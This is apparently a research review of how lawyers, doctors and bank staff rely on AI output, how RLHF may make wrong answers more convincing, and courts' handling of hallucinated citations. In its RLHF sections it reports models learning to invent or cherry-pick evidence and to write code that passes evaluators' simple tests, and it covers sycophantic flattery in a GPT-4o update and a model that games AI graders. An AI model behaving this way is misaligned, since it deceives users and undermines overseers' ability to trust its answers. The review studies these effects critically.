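The main legal experiments have measured the quality and speed of students' work with AI, so they are weaker evidence of how often practising lawyers miss errors. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, the University of Minnesota's first trial of newer AI tools, upper-level law students completed six legal tasks using Vincent AI (a product that searches legal sources), OpenAI's o1-preview (a general reasoning model), or no AI.

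Vincent and o1-preview both significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by about 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. But the work of students who used o1-preview contained some hallucinations, while the work of those who used Vincent contained about as many as work done without AI.

A hallucination in finished work is an error the student didn't catch. To know what share of errors students caught, researchers would also have to count the ones the AI produced. Vincent might have produced very few, or students might have removed them. Leaving in two false statements would mean students had reviewed carefully if o1-preview had produced 20, but not if it had produced only two.

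The second Minnesota trial tested whether using AI early in a task harms students' own reasoning. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, written by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, describes the trial. Four law professors gave about 100 students five sources on an unfamiliar area of property law. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a memo summarizing the rule, and the other worked without it. Both groups then answered questions without AI or notes, wrote a second memo applying the rule to new facts without AI, and had 20 minutes to revise that memo with Gemini.

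The students who used AI at the start wrote better first memos in less time. Afterwards, they understood the law no worse than the others and did better when they applied it on their own. This is evidence against the idea that AI users stop thinking, at least over a few hours. But the final revision often made the memos slightly worse. It tended to weaken the stronger students' work and improve the weaker students' work.

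That last result is probably the closest the trial came to measuring over-reliance, because some students accepted changes that made their own memos worse. The short time limit may have been responsible, and the professors advise lawyers not to turn to AI when they are rushed or tired. Testing whether the time limit was responsible would require comparing students who had 20 minutes with others who had longer. A slightly worse memo also doesn't necessarily contain a false statement, since an edit can weaken an argument without getting the law wrong.

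AI can save time without obviously lowering the quality of work. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints to read, with or without AI highlighting and a one-sentence AI summary. The students had to find relevant passages and judge the quality of the complaints. Highlighting cut the time they took by 30% with no drop in the measured quality of their work. Summaries made no difference. Students with both were faster than those without AI but slower than those with only highlighting.

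Highlighting may have worked because it pointed students to the original text, so they could check the AI's choice largely by reading the passage. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI. The experiment compared kinds of assistance and did not test whether students noticed when the AI highlighted the wrong passage.

Some of the earlier studies that Nielsen and colleagues review did include working professionals, many of whom made little use of the advice. Courts in the United States use statistical scores that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2013, one team estimated that about half of the practitioners required to use such tools did so only as a formality, often making decisions that didn't fit the scores. Judges in Virginia responded to the scores selectively, and the overall imprisonment rate did not fall as the state had hoped. But a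 later study in Travis County, Texas, found that introducing scores reduced pretrial detention.

These officials were using scores, not chatbots, and a score is easier to ignore than a well-written draft. Disagreeing with a score is also not always a mistake. But the results make it hard to claim that legal professionals generally defer to machines.

### Bank staff and credit assessments

In finance, Yang and colleagues found some evidence of AI influence at a German savings bank. After staff saw the AI's risk assessments, about 12 more of every 100 decisions agreed with its recommendations. This doesn't show over-reliance, because the changes could all have corrected bankers' mistakes or all have introduced new ones.

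A proper test would resemble the Pakistani trial. Loan officers could receive applications in which the AI understates some applicants' debts, although the bank statements on file show the true amount. A comparison group would assess the same applications without AI, so researchers could subtract the loans officers would have approved anyway. The medical rates are a poor substitute because financial tasks vary so much in how easy they are to check.

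### Right answers that professionals ignore

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which fifty US physicians worked through complex fictional cases, half of them with access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. According to Sánchez's review, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had access to it might have done better by relying on it more.

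The physicians could have scored much higher with the AI's help than they did. They may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impression or dismissed suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial didn't test these explanations. If access to sound AI advice adds only about two points, as it did here, most of the 14-point gap in the Pakistani trial was probably harm from the planted errors rather than the loss of good advice. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the two trials used different cases and doctors.

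In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the doctors' accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved and one got worse. Two kinds of mistake account for most of the 128 final answers that were wrong. In 61 cases the doctor did not correct a wrong answer when the AI was right, and in 17 the doctor gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In another 44 cases the doctor and the AI were both wrong, and in six the doctor gave up a right answer that the AI shared.

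Only the 17 are clear over-reliance, but some of the 44 may be too. That group would include a doctor who was unsure, saw the AI make the same mistake and stopped looking. Since the answer didn't change, nobody can tell from these results whether the AI influenced it. Even if all 44 were over-reliance, the total would be 61, the same as the number of right answers that doctors ignored.

Clinicians also leave most AI-drafted messages unused. At a large New York health system, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). That figure exaggerates their resistance, because 80% of the messages received no reply. The Stanford data are a better comparison, since clinicians replied to all 1,570 messages and used only 132 of the drafts. The program found no errors in 1,263 drafts,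 so clinicians must have discarded at least 1,131 with no detected fault. Some of these surely had faults that the program missed, and for others a two-word reply may have been quicker.

The largest trial of how doctors respond to a chatbot in real consultations also found little sign that they deferred to it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. Two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment, and it wrote the specialist a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations took 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who hadn't used it.

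The researchers then looked for traces of the chatbot in the specialists' notes. A program was little better than chance at telling chatbot patients' notes from other patients' notes. The researchers also found no significant difference in any of the five areas they compared, including diagnoses, tests and treatment plans. They describe these results as compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

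The study is good evidence that the chatbot didn't change the doctors' notes much overall, but weaker evidence about whether doctors accept wrong answers. The chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the doctors' in about two-thirds of the reports that researchers compared, and most of the rest had no doctor's diagnosis to compare. If the chatbot usually suggests what a doctor would have written, a doctor who copies it will usually write the same notes as one who ignores it. Copying would be visible only where the chatbot was wrong, and a few such cases could easily go unnoticed among hundreds of ordinary ones. The researchers planted no errors, so they couldn't look at those cases separately.

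### Why errors pass without a supervision claim

These experiments support causal conclusions only about what the researchers varied. In Pakistan they varied whether the advice was sound, so we know that flawed advice caused the lower scores, but not why doctors accepted it. They may have done so because they had an average of 12.5 minutes for each patient, because the answers were fluent, or because some of them didn't know enough about the condition to spot the error. To find out how much time pressure matters, researchers would have to give some doctors longer. Researchers also couldn't assign radiologists their level of experience, so the very experienced ones may have resisted wrong suggestions for another reason, such as more confidence in their own judgement.

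Sánchez offers the hypothesis that much depends on how hard it is to check the AI's answer. In breast cancer screening, the AI marks an area and the radiologist looks at it. A Swedish trial with over 105,000 women found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. An earlier analysis of the same trial found the same rate of false alarms in both groups, so radiologists evidently didn't accept every mark. Checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as working out the diagnosis yourself. The hypothesis fits the other-causes view well, and it would explain why doctors both accept wrong diagnoses and ignore right ones, since they can't easily tell them apart.

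Deference may not be specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

The published accounts of these experiments don't mention any claim that a person had checked the AI's answers. Doctors can therefore over-rely on AI without being told this, as the students tested by Jones and colleagues did. The doctors may have already believed it, since many people have heard that ChatGPT learned from human feedback, but that can't explain why the radiologists followed invented suggestions from a product they had never heard of. They had a reason to trust the product because it had already given them ten correct answers in a row.

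A supervision claim could still lead people to accept more wrong answers, but how many more depends on how many they already accept. If doctors accept 30 in 100 without a claim, it could add up to 70, but if they accept 80, as radiologists did with some of the AI's lists, it can add at most 20. An experiment that tested supervision claims only on very persuasive answers might therefore find little effect, even if the same claims made a real difference to answers that doctors would otherwise have questioned.

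## Whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing

Human feedback can affect doctors and lawyers who have never read a supervision claim, because it shapes the answers they read. During training, raters choose the answer that looks better to them. If they tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, answers containing it can score well, and the model may learn to make that mistake more often. The mistakes that remain after training would then be the ones people find hardest to notice.

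### How raters' mistakes get into the answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to how developers collect feedback. Developers want correct answers, but establishing what is correct can take several experts with no time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training. Instead, they usually train a reward model to imitate the judgements of individual people in a hurry. If those people tend to approve assertive, flattering or long answers, the reward model will score such answers highly.

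Suppose raters compare two answers about the 82-year-old patient on a blood thinner. The confident answer says that age alone justifies a lower dose, which is wrong. The hedged answer says a lower dose requires two of three conditions, so the dose probably shouldn't change until someone has checked the patient's weight and kidney function. Of 100 raters, 30 look up the rule and choose the hedged answer. The other 70 judge by appearance, and 56 of them choose the confident answer, so the wrong answer wins 56 to 44.

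A reward model that fits these votes exactly scores the wrong answer higher by ln(56/44), or about 0.24 points. That is a small gap, but optimisation can magnify it. If the model could write only these two answers, the average reward minus the KL penalty would be highest when:

odds of the wrong answer after training = odds before training × exp(gap / β)

If the model gave the wrong answer 40% of the time before training and β is 0.1, training raises the odds of a wrong answer from 0.67 to about 7.4. The model then gives the wrong answer 88% of the time, although only 56% of raters preferred it.

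The same arithmetic favours the right answer if more raters check. With 60 checkers instead of 30, the right answer gets 68 votes, and the trained model gives the wrong one less than once in 1,000 times. The votes would split about evenly with 37 or 38 checkers. Real training is much messier, but the example shows why a modest change in how carefully raters work could have a large effect on the answers.

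Reward models seem to penalize hedging. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), a good reward model should never score a hedged right answer above a plain one, or a plain wrong answer above a hedged one. All the reward models tested scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

They don't necessarily reward bluster, though. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, describes research in which plain statements scored higher than statements with words that stress certainty, while hedged statements got negative scores. This may be worse for professional readers than bluster, because a doctor might be suspicious of "undoubtedly" but would get no such warning from a wrong dose stated plainly.

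*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise admissions of uncertainty and so teach models to assert things by default, but it doesn't test this in an experiment. Reward models can also have biases that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of reward models and AI judges with those of people. The models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. On pairs that tested vagueness and jargon, their preferences differed from people's in more than half of cases. Some of the bias may therefore come from accidental patterns in the training data.

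### An experiment with hurried evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers from Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had the story in front of them, but at about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) it was too long for most people to read in that time. In the programming task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

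The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on chatbot users' general preferences, the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This rule agreed with evaluators' judgements almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

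| Task | Rise in approval of all outputs | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. When the reward was based on similar arguments, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The trained models had learned effective tricks, such as inventing or cherry-picking evidence from the story and writing programs that were harder to read but passed the sort of tests evaluators would try.

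These were small models, even for 2024, and later work has cast serious doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each story to about 480 tokens during training. In 86–88% of cases, the shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The code never gave the reward model the story. Because the language model usually had no way to find the right answer and the reward model had no way to recognise one, training could improve little except how plausible the argument sounded.

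The critics then re-ran the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full stories and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at around 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text mattered a lot.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that cutting long texts short is common in training software and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise. They also say they withheld the story from the reward model because real raters can't check a long document for every answer. The second point is a good one, since a rater with a few minutes for a legal memo won't read the 30 cases it cites. But a rater can open one or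 two of them, while the reward model in this experiment couldn't check anything.

The programming result has held up better. The code cut short about a third of the problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the flaws they found explained most of the effect there. They also agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The corrected experiment did not include a human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the wrong answers that remained after training were more convincing than those before it. Even if they were, people might accept fewer wrong answers overall, because there were fewer to accept. Before training, 51 of every 100 answers were wrong. If the approval rates from the original experiment applied, evaluators would approve 46.7% of those, or about 24. After training, 28 were wrong, and evaluators would approve 70.2% of them, or about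 20.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has described a case in which user ratings seem to have made a commercial product worse. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

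OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

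Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had a specific test for flattery, and OpenAI released it because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let problems such as hallucination and deception block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression. The company could truthfully have said that experts had tested the update without mentioning their doubts.

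Flattery can mislead professionals in a different way from fluent writing. A doctor might ask, "Age alone is enough to lower the dose, isn't it?" If the assistant agrees, the doctor seems to have a second opinion but has only heard their own repeated. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how often the update agreed with false statements or how often people acted on its advice, so it is evidence of how the model behaved, not of how much people relied on it.

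Chandna and colleagues also distinguish feedback from users from feedback from paid raters. A user may reward an answer because it contains good news, whereas a paid rater has instructions and no personal stake in the answer. The GPT-4o episode is therefore better evidence about the risks of customer ratings than about RLHF in general. The episode may be relevant to professional products with feedback buttons, if vendors train on the clicks.

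### How accurate people think the answers are

A model's uncertainty is of little use to users unless its answers express it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) defines the *calibration gap* as the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's confidence in them. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to an answer, which may not appear in its written answer. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

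Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to one answer about a drug and 50% to another, but explains both in the same assured tone. A doctor who is 85% confident in each is slightly underconfident in the first and 35 points overconfident in the second. The doctor also has no reason to check the second answer before the first.

In experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions, people tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers with the model's ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people judged accuracy better. Tone can therefore be informative if it varies with how likely the answer is to be right.

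RLHF could widen the calibration gap if it rewards long answers and unhedged claims, but these experiments don't test that, because they didn't compare a model before and after RLHF. A model trained only to imitate textbooks might also write long, confident explanations.

Older research suggests that supporting material can also make people overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some with a model's explanation, some with retrieved passages and some with neither. Their average confidence in wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People with no help had low confidence, which was reasonable because they were mostly guessing. Those who saw only explanations were less confident than those who saw retrieved passages, whether they were right or wrong. Time spent on the task had almost no overall correlation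 with accuracy (0.099), although people may have spent longer on harder claims.

### How often models guess

If RLHF inevitably taught models to hide their ignorance, all the leading models should do it to a similar extent. They don't. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions in fields including health, law and business, and measures how often they guess when they don't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

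hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out right answers, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

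The published scores are enough to work out roughly what three of these models did with every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Claude Opus 5.5 got the most questions right, but it also gave over three times as many wrong answers as Carbon. The better choice for a professional depends on how easily they can spot a wrong answer. With Claude Opus 5.5, a lawyer who looks everything up gets seven more right answers and suffers little harm from the extra errors. But if the lawyer checks only answers that sound doubtful, a model that answers "I don't know" may be better.

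*AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests what models can recall without search tools or documents, and its questions are deliberately hard. An assistant that searches a drug reference should need to guess less, so a doctor can't use these rates to predict how often a medical product will guess.

Rates have also changed quickly within companies. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Its successor's rate was 38 points lower, at about 50%, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, and Gemini 4 Argon then reached 4%. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, as Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September. Artificial Analysis removed some of the easier questions in October, so the older figures aren't strictly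 comparable with the newer ones, but that is unlikely to explain changes this large.

Lambert reported that leading laboratories still buy human preference data, so it seems unlikely that RLHF alone could produce rates of both 4% and 59%. RLHF could still affect the rates. Google's raters may have had better instructions, or its reward may have given less weight to their preferences, but companies publish too little about their training to tell. The figures do show that a company can sell a modern chatbot that rarely guesses.

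Test scoring is another good explanation for guessing, and it doesn't involve human raters. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that most tests give credit for right answers and don't penalize wrong ones. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting a question right. A guess then earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a company that wants a high score has a reason to build a model that always guesses. If each wrong answer loses a point, the same guess earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, so declining to answer is better.

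Training experiments on small models support this explanation. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), rewarding only correctness, with no human preferences, produced the most overconfident models. Rewards that included a Brier score produced well-calibrated ones. This score usually penalises the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average penalty is therefore lowest when stated confidence matches accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.21 if its stated confidence is 70% and 0.30 if it is 100%.

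A model may also have learned to win approval from AI graders rather than from people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even where that differs from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is consistent with developers now leaving much of the grading to AI.

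### When human feedback helps

Defenders of RLHF can point out that human feedback makes models more useful, and that the answers people like are often better. The strongest support comes from the corrected reading experiment. Its reward model was trained on ordinary chatbot users' preferences, yet training against it raised accuracy by 23 points once both models were given the story.

Human feedback can also help models state their confidence more accurately. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites research in which models' numerical confidence estimates became better calibrated after RLHF, even though their internal probabilities became less so. The review also concludes that RLHF tends to make models' wording overconfident, so a doctor might get a more reliable warning from "I'm 60% sure" than from the tone of the answer.

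Developers can correct the bias against hedging too. In *One Bias After Another*, an adjustment to the reward models significantly reduced this bias in every model tested. The adjusted models scored hedged answers higher on questions they would otherwise have got wrong, and still scored direct answers higher on those they got right. That is much better than rewarding hedging everywhere, which would teach an assistant to add "consult a specialist" to every answer, so doctors couldn't tell which ones to check.

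To stop raters from rewarding fluent mistakes, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests fact-checking, expert labels and answers grounded in retrieved sources. But experts have blind spots too. If pharmacists seldom notice that an answer leaves out a rare drug interaction, training on their ratings will do little to correct the omission, and the doctors who use the product may not notice it either. Feedback from physicians could therefore remove many of the errors a physician would have caught anyway. Fact-checking against a drug reference is less prone to this problem because it doesn't depend on what the rater remembers.

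No study found so far has tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to doctors, lawyers or finance professionals. The evaluators in Wen's reading task were general readers, and those in the programming task were students judging work in their own subject. The diagnostic trials used doctors, but showed them finished commercial models or simulated advice, with no pre-RLHF version for comparison. Professionals know more than Wen's evaluators did, but they may spend less time on each answer. The specialists in the Chinese hospital trial read each chatbot report in about 15 seconds, whereas Wen's evaluators had three minutes for an argument.

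A test of RLHF should train one copy of a model on ratings from hurried laypeople and another on ratings from lawyers who have opened the cited cases. Other lawyers should then check answers from both copies and from the original model. If they miss more errors after RLHF only in the copy trained on laypeople's ratings, the fault lies in how those raters worked. If they also miss more in the copy trained on lawyers' ratings, even careful expert feedback makes errors harder to spot, and vendors would have to weigh that against any reduction in the number of errors.

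## What professionals relied on when unchecked AI output caused harm

When a lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case, the judge often orders the lawyer to explain how the citation got there. These explanations concern real professional work, and some lawyers say in them what they had trusted. If claims that humans supervise an AI often led lawyers to skip their checks, we might expect a few of these lawyers to mention such a claim.

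### False citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI made up. By late November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

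Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. It also includes some decisions in which the court discussed an allegation of AI use without confirming it. It isn't meant to count every false citation or every use of AI in court.

An entry doesn't necessarily mean anyone was punished. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 587 US entries involving a lawyer. Only 116 recorded a professional sanction. Others recorded a warning or an order to explain.

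UK case counts depend heavily on what people include. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by the end of October. A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases for 2026 in published judgments from England and Wales, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Bureau covered a shorter period and a smaller area, but it also included other problems with AI. In one case, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a mother into a statement that would make a judge weep. The officer wanted moving prose and a heavy sentence, so the case provides little evidence about trust in AI's accuracy.

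The number of US entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by early October 2026. But the worldwide quarterly count now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, 19% fewer than in the first. By late November, he had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

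Some of the drop may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. Adding the 1,390 cases from the four quarters of 2026 gives 2,102, 232 short of the November total. Charlotin has therefore probably added over 200 older decisions this year, and may add many recent ones next year.

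Even a complete database couldn't tell us how often AI misleads lawyers. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are*, written by a legal software vendor, compares about 955 US entries with roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023. That gives one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. But many of those 40 million cases involved no AI, and the vendor acknowledges that the count covers only hallucinations that someone caught. A better estimate would be:

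error rate in AI-assisted cases = documented rate / (share of cases with AI-assisted filings × share of errors documented)

Nobody knows what share of cases involve AI or what share of the resulting errors courts document. If lawyers and litigants used AI in half of all cases and courts documented half of the errors, about one AI-assisted case in 10,000 would contain an error. If they used it in a tenth of cases and courts documented one error in 20, the figure would be about one in 200. Neither figure would measure over-reliance, because both would leave out the AI mistakes that lawyers remove before filing.

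### Which lawyers get caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 US cases from the database, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms with two to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

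Small firms may be caught so often because they file so many briefs. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices. If such firms filed 90% of all briefs, their 90% share of the incidents would match their share of filings. If they filed 80%, a brief from a small firm would be 2.25 times as likely to end up in the sample as one from a larger firm. That difference could arise because small firms use AI more, check its output less, or have nobody else in the office to read the draft.

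Only 34 of the 114 cases identified an AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in six and LexisNexis's in three. Vaquill's larger count is similar, with 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers naming a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

Specialist products therefore appear in about a quarter to a third of the entries that name a tool. We can't tell from this whether they are safer than ChatGPT, since we don't know how many briefs lawyers write with each. But lawyers also get into trouble with tools made for their profession, whose vendors are the most likely to advertise expert involvement. In about four-fifths of the entries the tool is unknown, so we can't check what its vendor had promised.

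### United States v. Farris

*Farris*, decided by the Sixth Circuit in April 2026, involved one of these products. John Farris had pleaded guilty in Kentucky, and the trial court raised his sentencing level because he had led others in drug trafficking. He appealed the increase. His court-appointed lawyer, paid with public money, filed a main brief and a reply.

The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI product from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. The judges then found three quotations that did not exist. One supposedly came from the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines, and the other two from earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*.

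Both decisions were real, but the brief misrepresented them. It said the court had reversed a similar increase in *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *Anthony*, the court did overturn an increase, but only because of how the trial court had counted the participants. The brief said there had been no evidence that the defendant supervised anyone, although the defendant had conceded being a supervisor.

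When the court demanded an explanation, the lawyer said a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours. He prepared the reply in much the same way, and it repeated two of the invented quotations. He said he was unfamiliar with the program and had never used it this way for an appeal. He admitted that he had not properly verified the draft, and accepted full responsibility.

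The lawyer could have checked many citations in six hours, but evidently spent the time on other work, which the court described only as supplementing the draft. Hours of editing may make a lawyer feel that they know a text well, even if they have never compared it with its sources.

The lawyer had no disciplinary record in 40 years, but the court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings. It also notified the Kentucky Bar Association. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

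The court warned that lawyers need to understand the risks of AI "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". It cited a study of such tools, but LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the products tested appear to be older versions. The opinion doesn't mention any claim that people supervised CoCounsel's answers. The lawyer also didn't say that he trusted the draft because it came from Westlaw, though that would be an understandable reason. *Farris* is strong evidence that a professional product can lead to unchecked errors, but it gives little evidence of why this lawyer didn't check the draft.

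### What lawyers said they had trusted

In September 2025, the technology news site 404 Media published *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, a collection of explanations from court records. Thirteen of the accounts fall mostly under four causes, and several mention more than one.

**Delegation.** In seven accounts, someone else had produced the draft or the false citations. A Florida lawyer with no experience of appeals hired a freelance paralegal, read the brief and filed it without looking at the cases it cited. The lawyer said they hadn't realised it contained AI text. In Texas, a law clerk used AI without telling the lawyer, who read the draft but didn't examine the cases closely. An Arizona lawyer relied on a brief writer's "professionalism and prior performance".

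These lawyers over-trusted a person, whose work contained the AI's errors. The same habit could make claims of human supervision persuasive, but the accounts show only that lawyers rely on people they have hired. They may trust a vendor's unnamed experts less.

An Indiana lawyer blamed a three-day deadline, and one in South Carolina blamed haste. Lawyers in Michigan said their internet connection failed shortly before midnight, when they were due to file about 1,500 pages of exhibits. They said they normally checked AI output strictly but missed errors in the rush. Two other lawyers described illness and the death of a spouse, which can also leave a person short of time and attention.

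A California lawyer fined $10,000 by an appeals court said he had not known that AI often invents legal sources. He had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A New York lawyer also said he had no idea AI could fabricate cases, and the South Carolina lawyer admitted to a naive understanding of the technology. Someone who doesn't know that AI invents cases has little reason to wonder whether a person has checked its answers for invented ones.

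A Louisiana lawyer trusted a known brand. She said she had verified her citations with Westlaw Precision, which she described as an AI-assisted research tool, when she should have used Westlaw's standalone database. Unlike most of the others, she described making a check, but she later said the tool she used could itself invent authorities. She couldn't show the court the research history because another lawyer, by then suspended from practice, had produced the citations, so her account is the only evidence of what the tool did.

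A lawyer in Washington DC whose brief contained false quotations had switched to an AI product from Lexis after 20 years of using Westlaw. "I have never had a problem or issue using this tool", the lawyer wrote, and admitted ignoring Lexis's warning to double-check citations. This fits Alimardani's idea of verification drift, in which good experiences gradually make users less careful. But the lawyer had also put the brief through two editing programs and didn't know when the false quotations had appeared, so the Lexis product may not have caused every error.

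Of the four causes, trust in a brand most resembles over-trust caused by the phrase "human feedback". Westlaw and Lexis built their reputations partly on human-edited legal material, and a lawyer could easily assume that their AI answers had received similar care. But neither lawyer said they had assumed this, and a long record of reliable search results would be enough to explain their trust.

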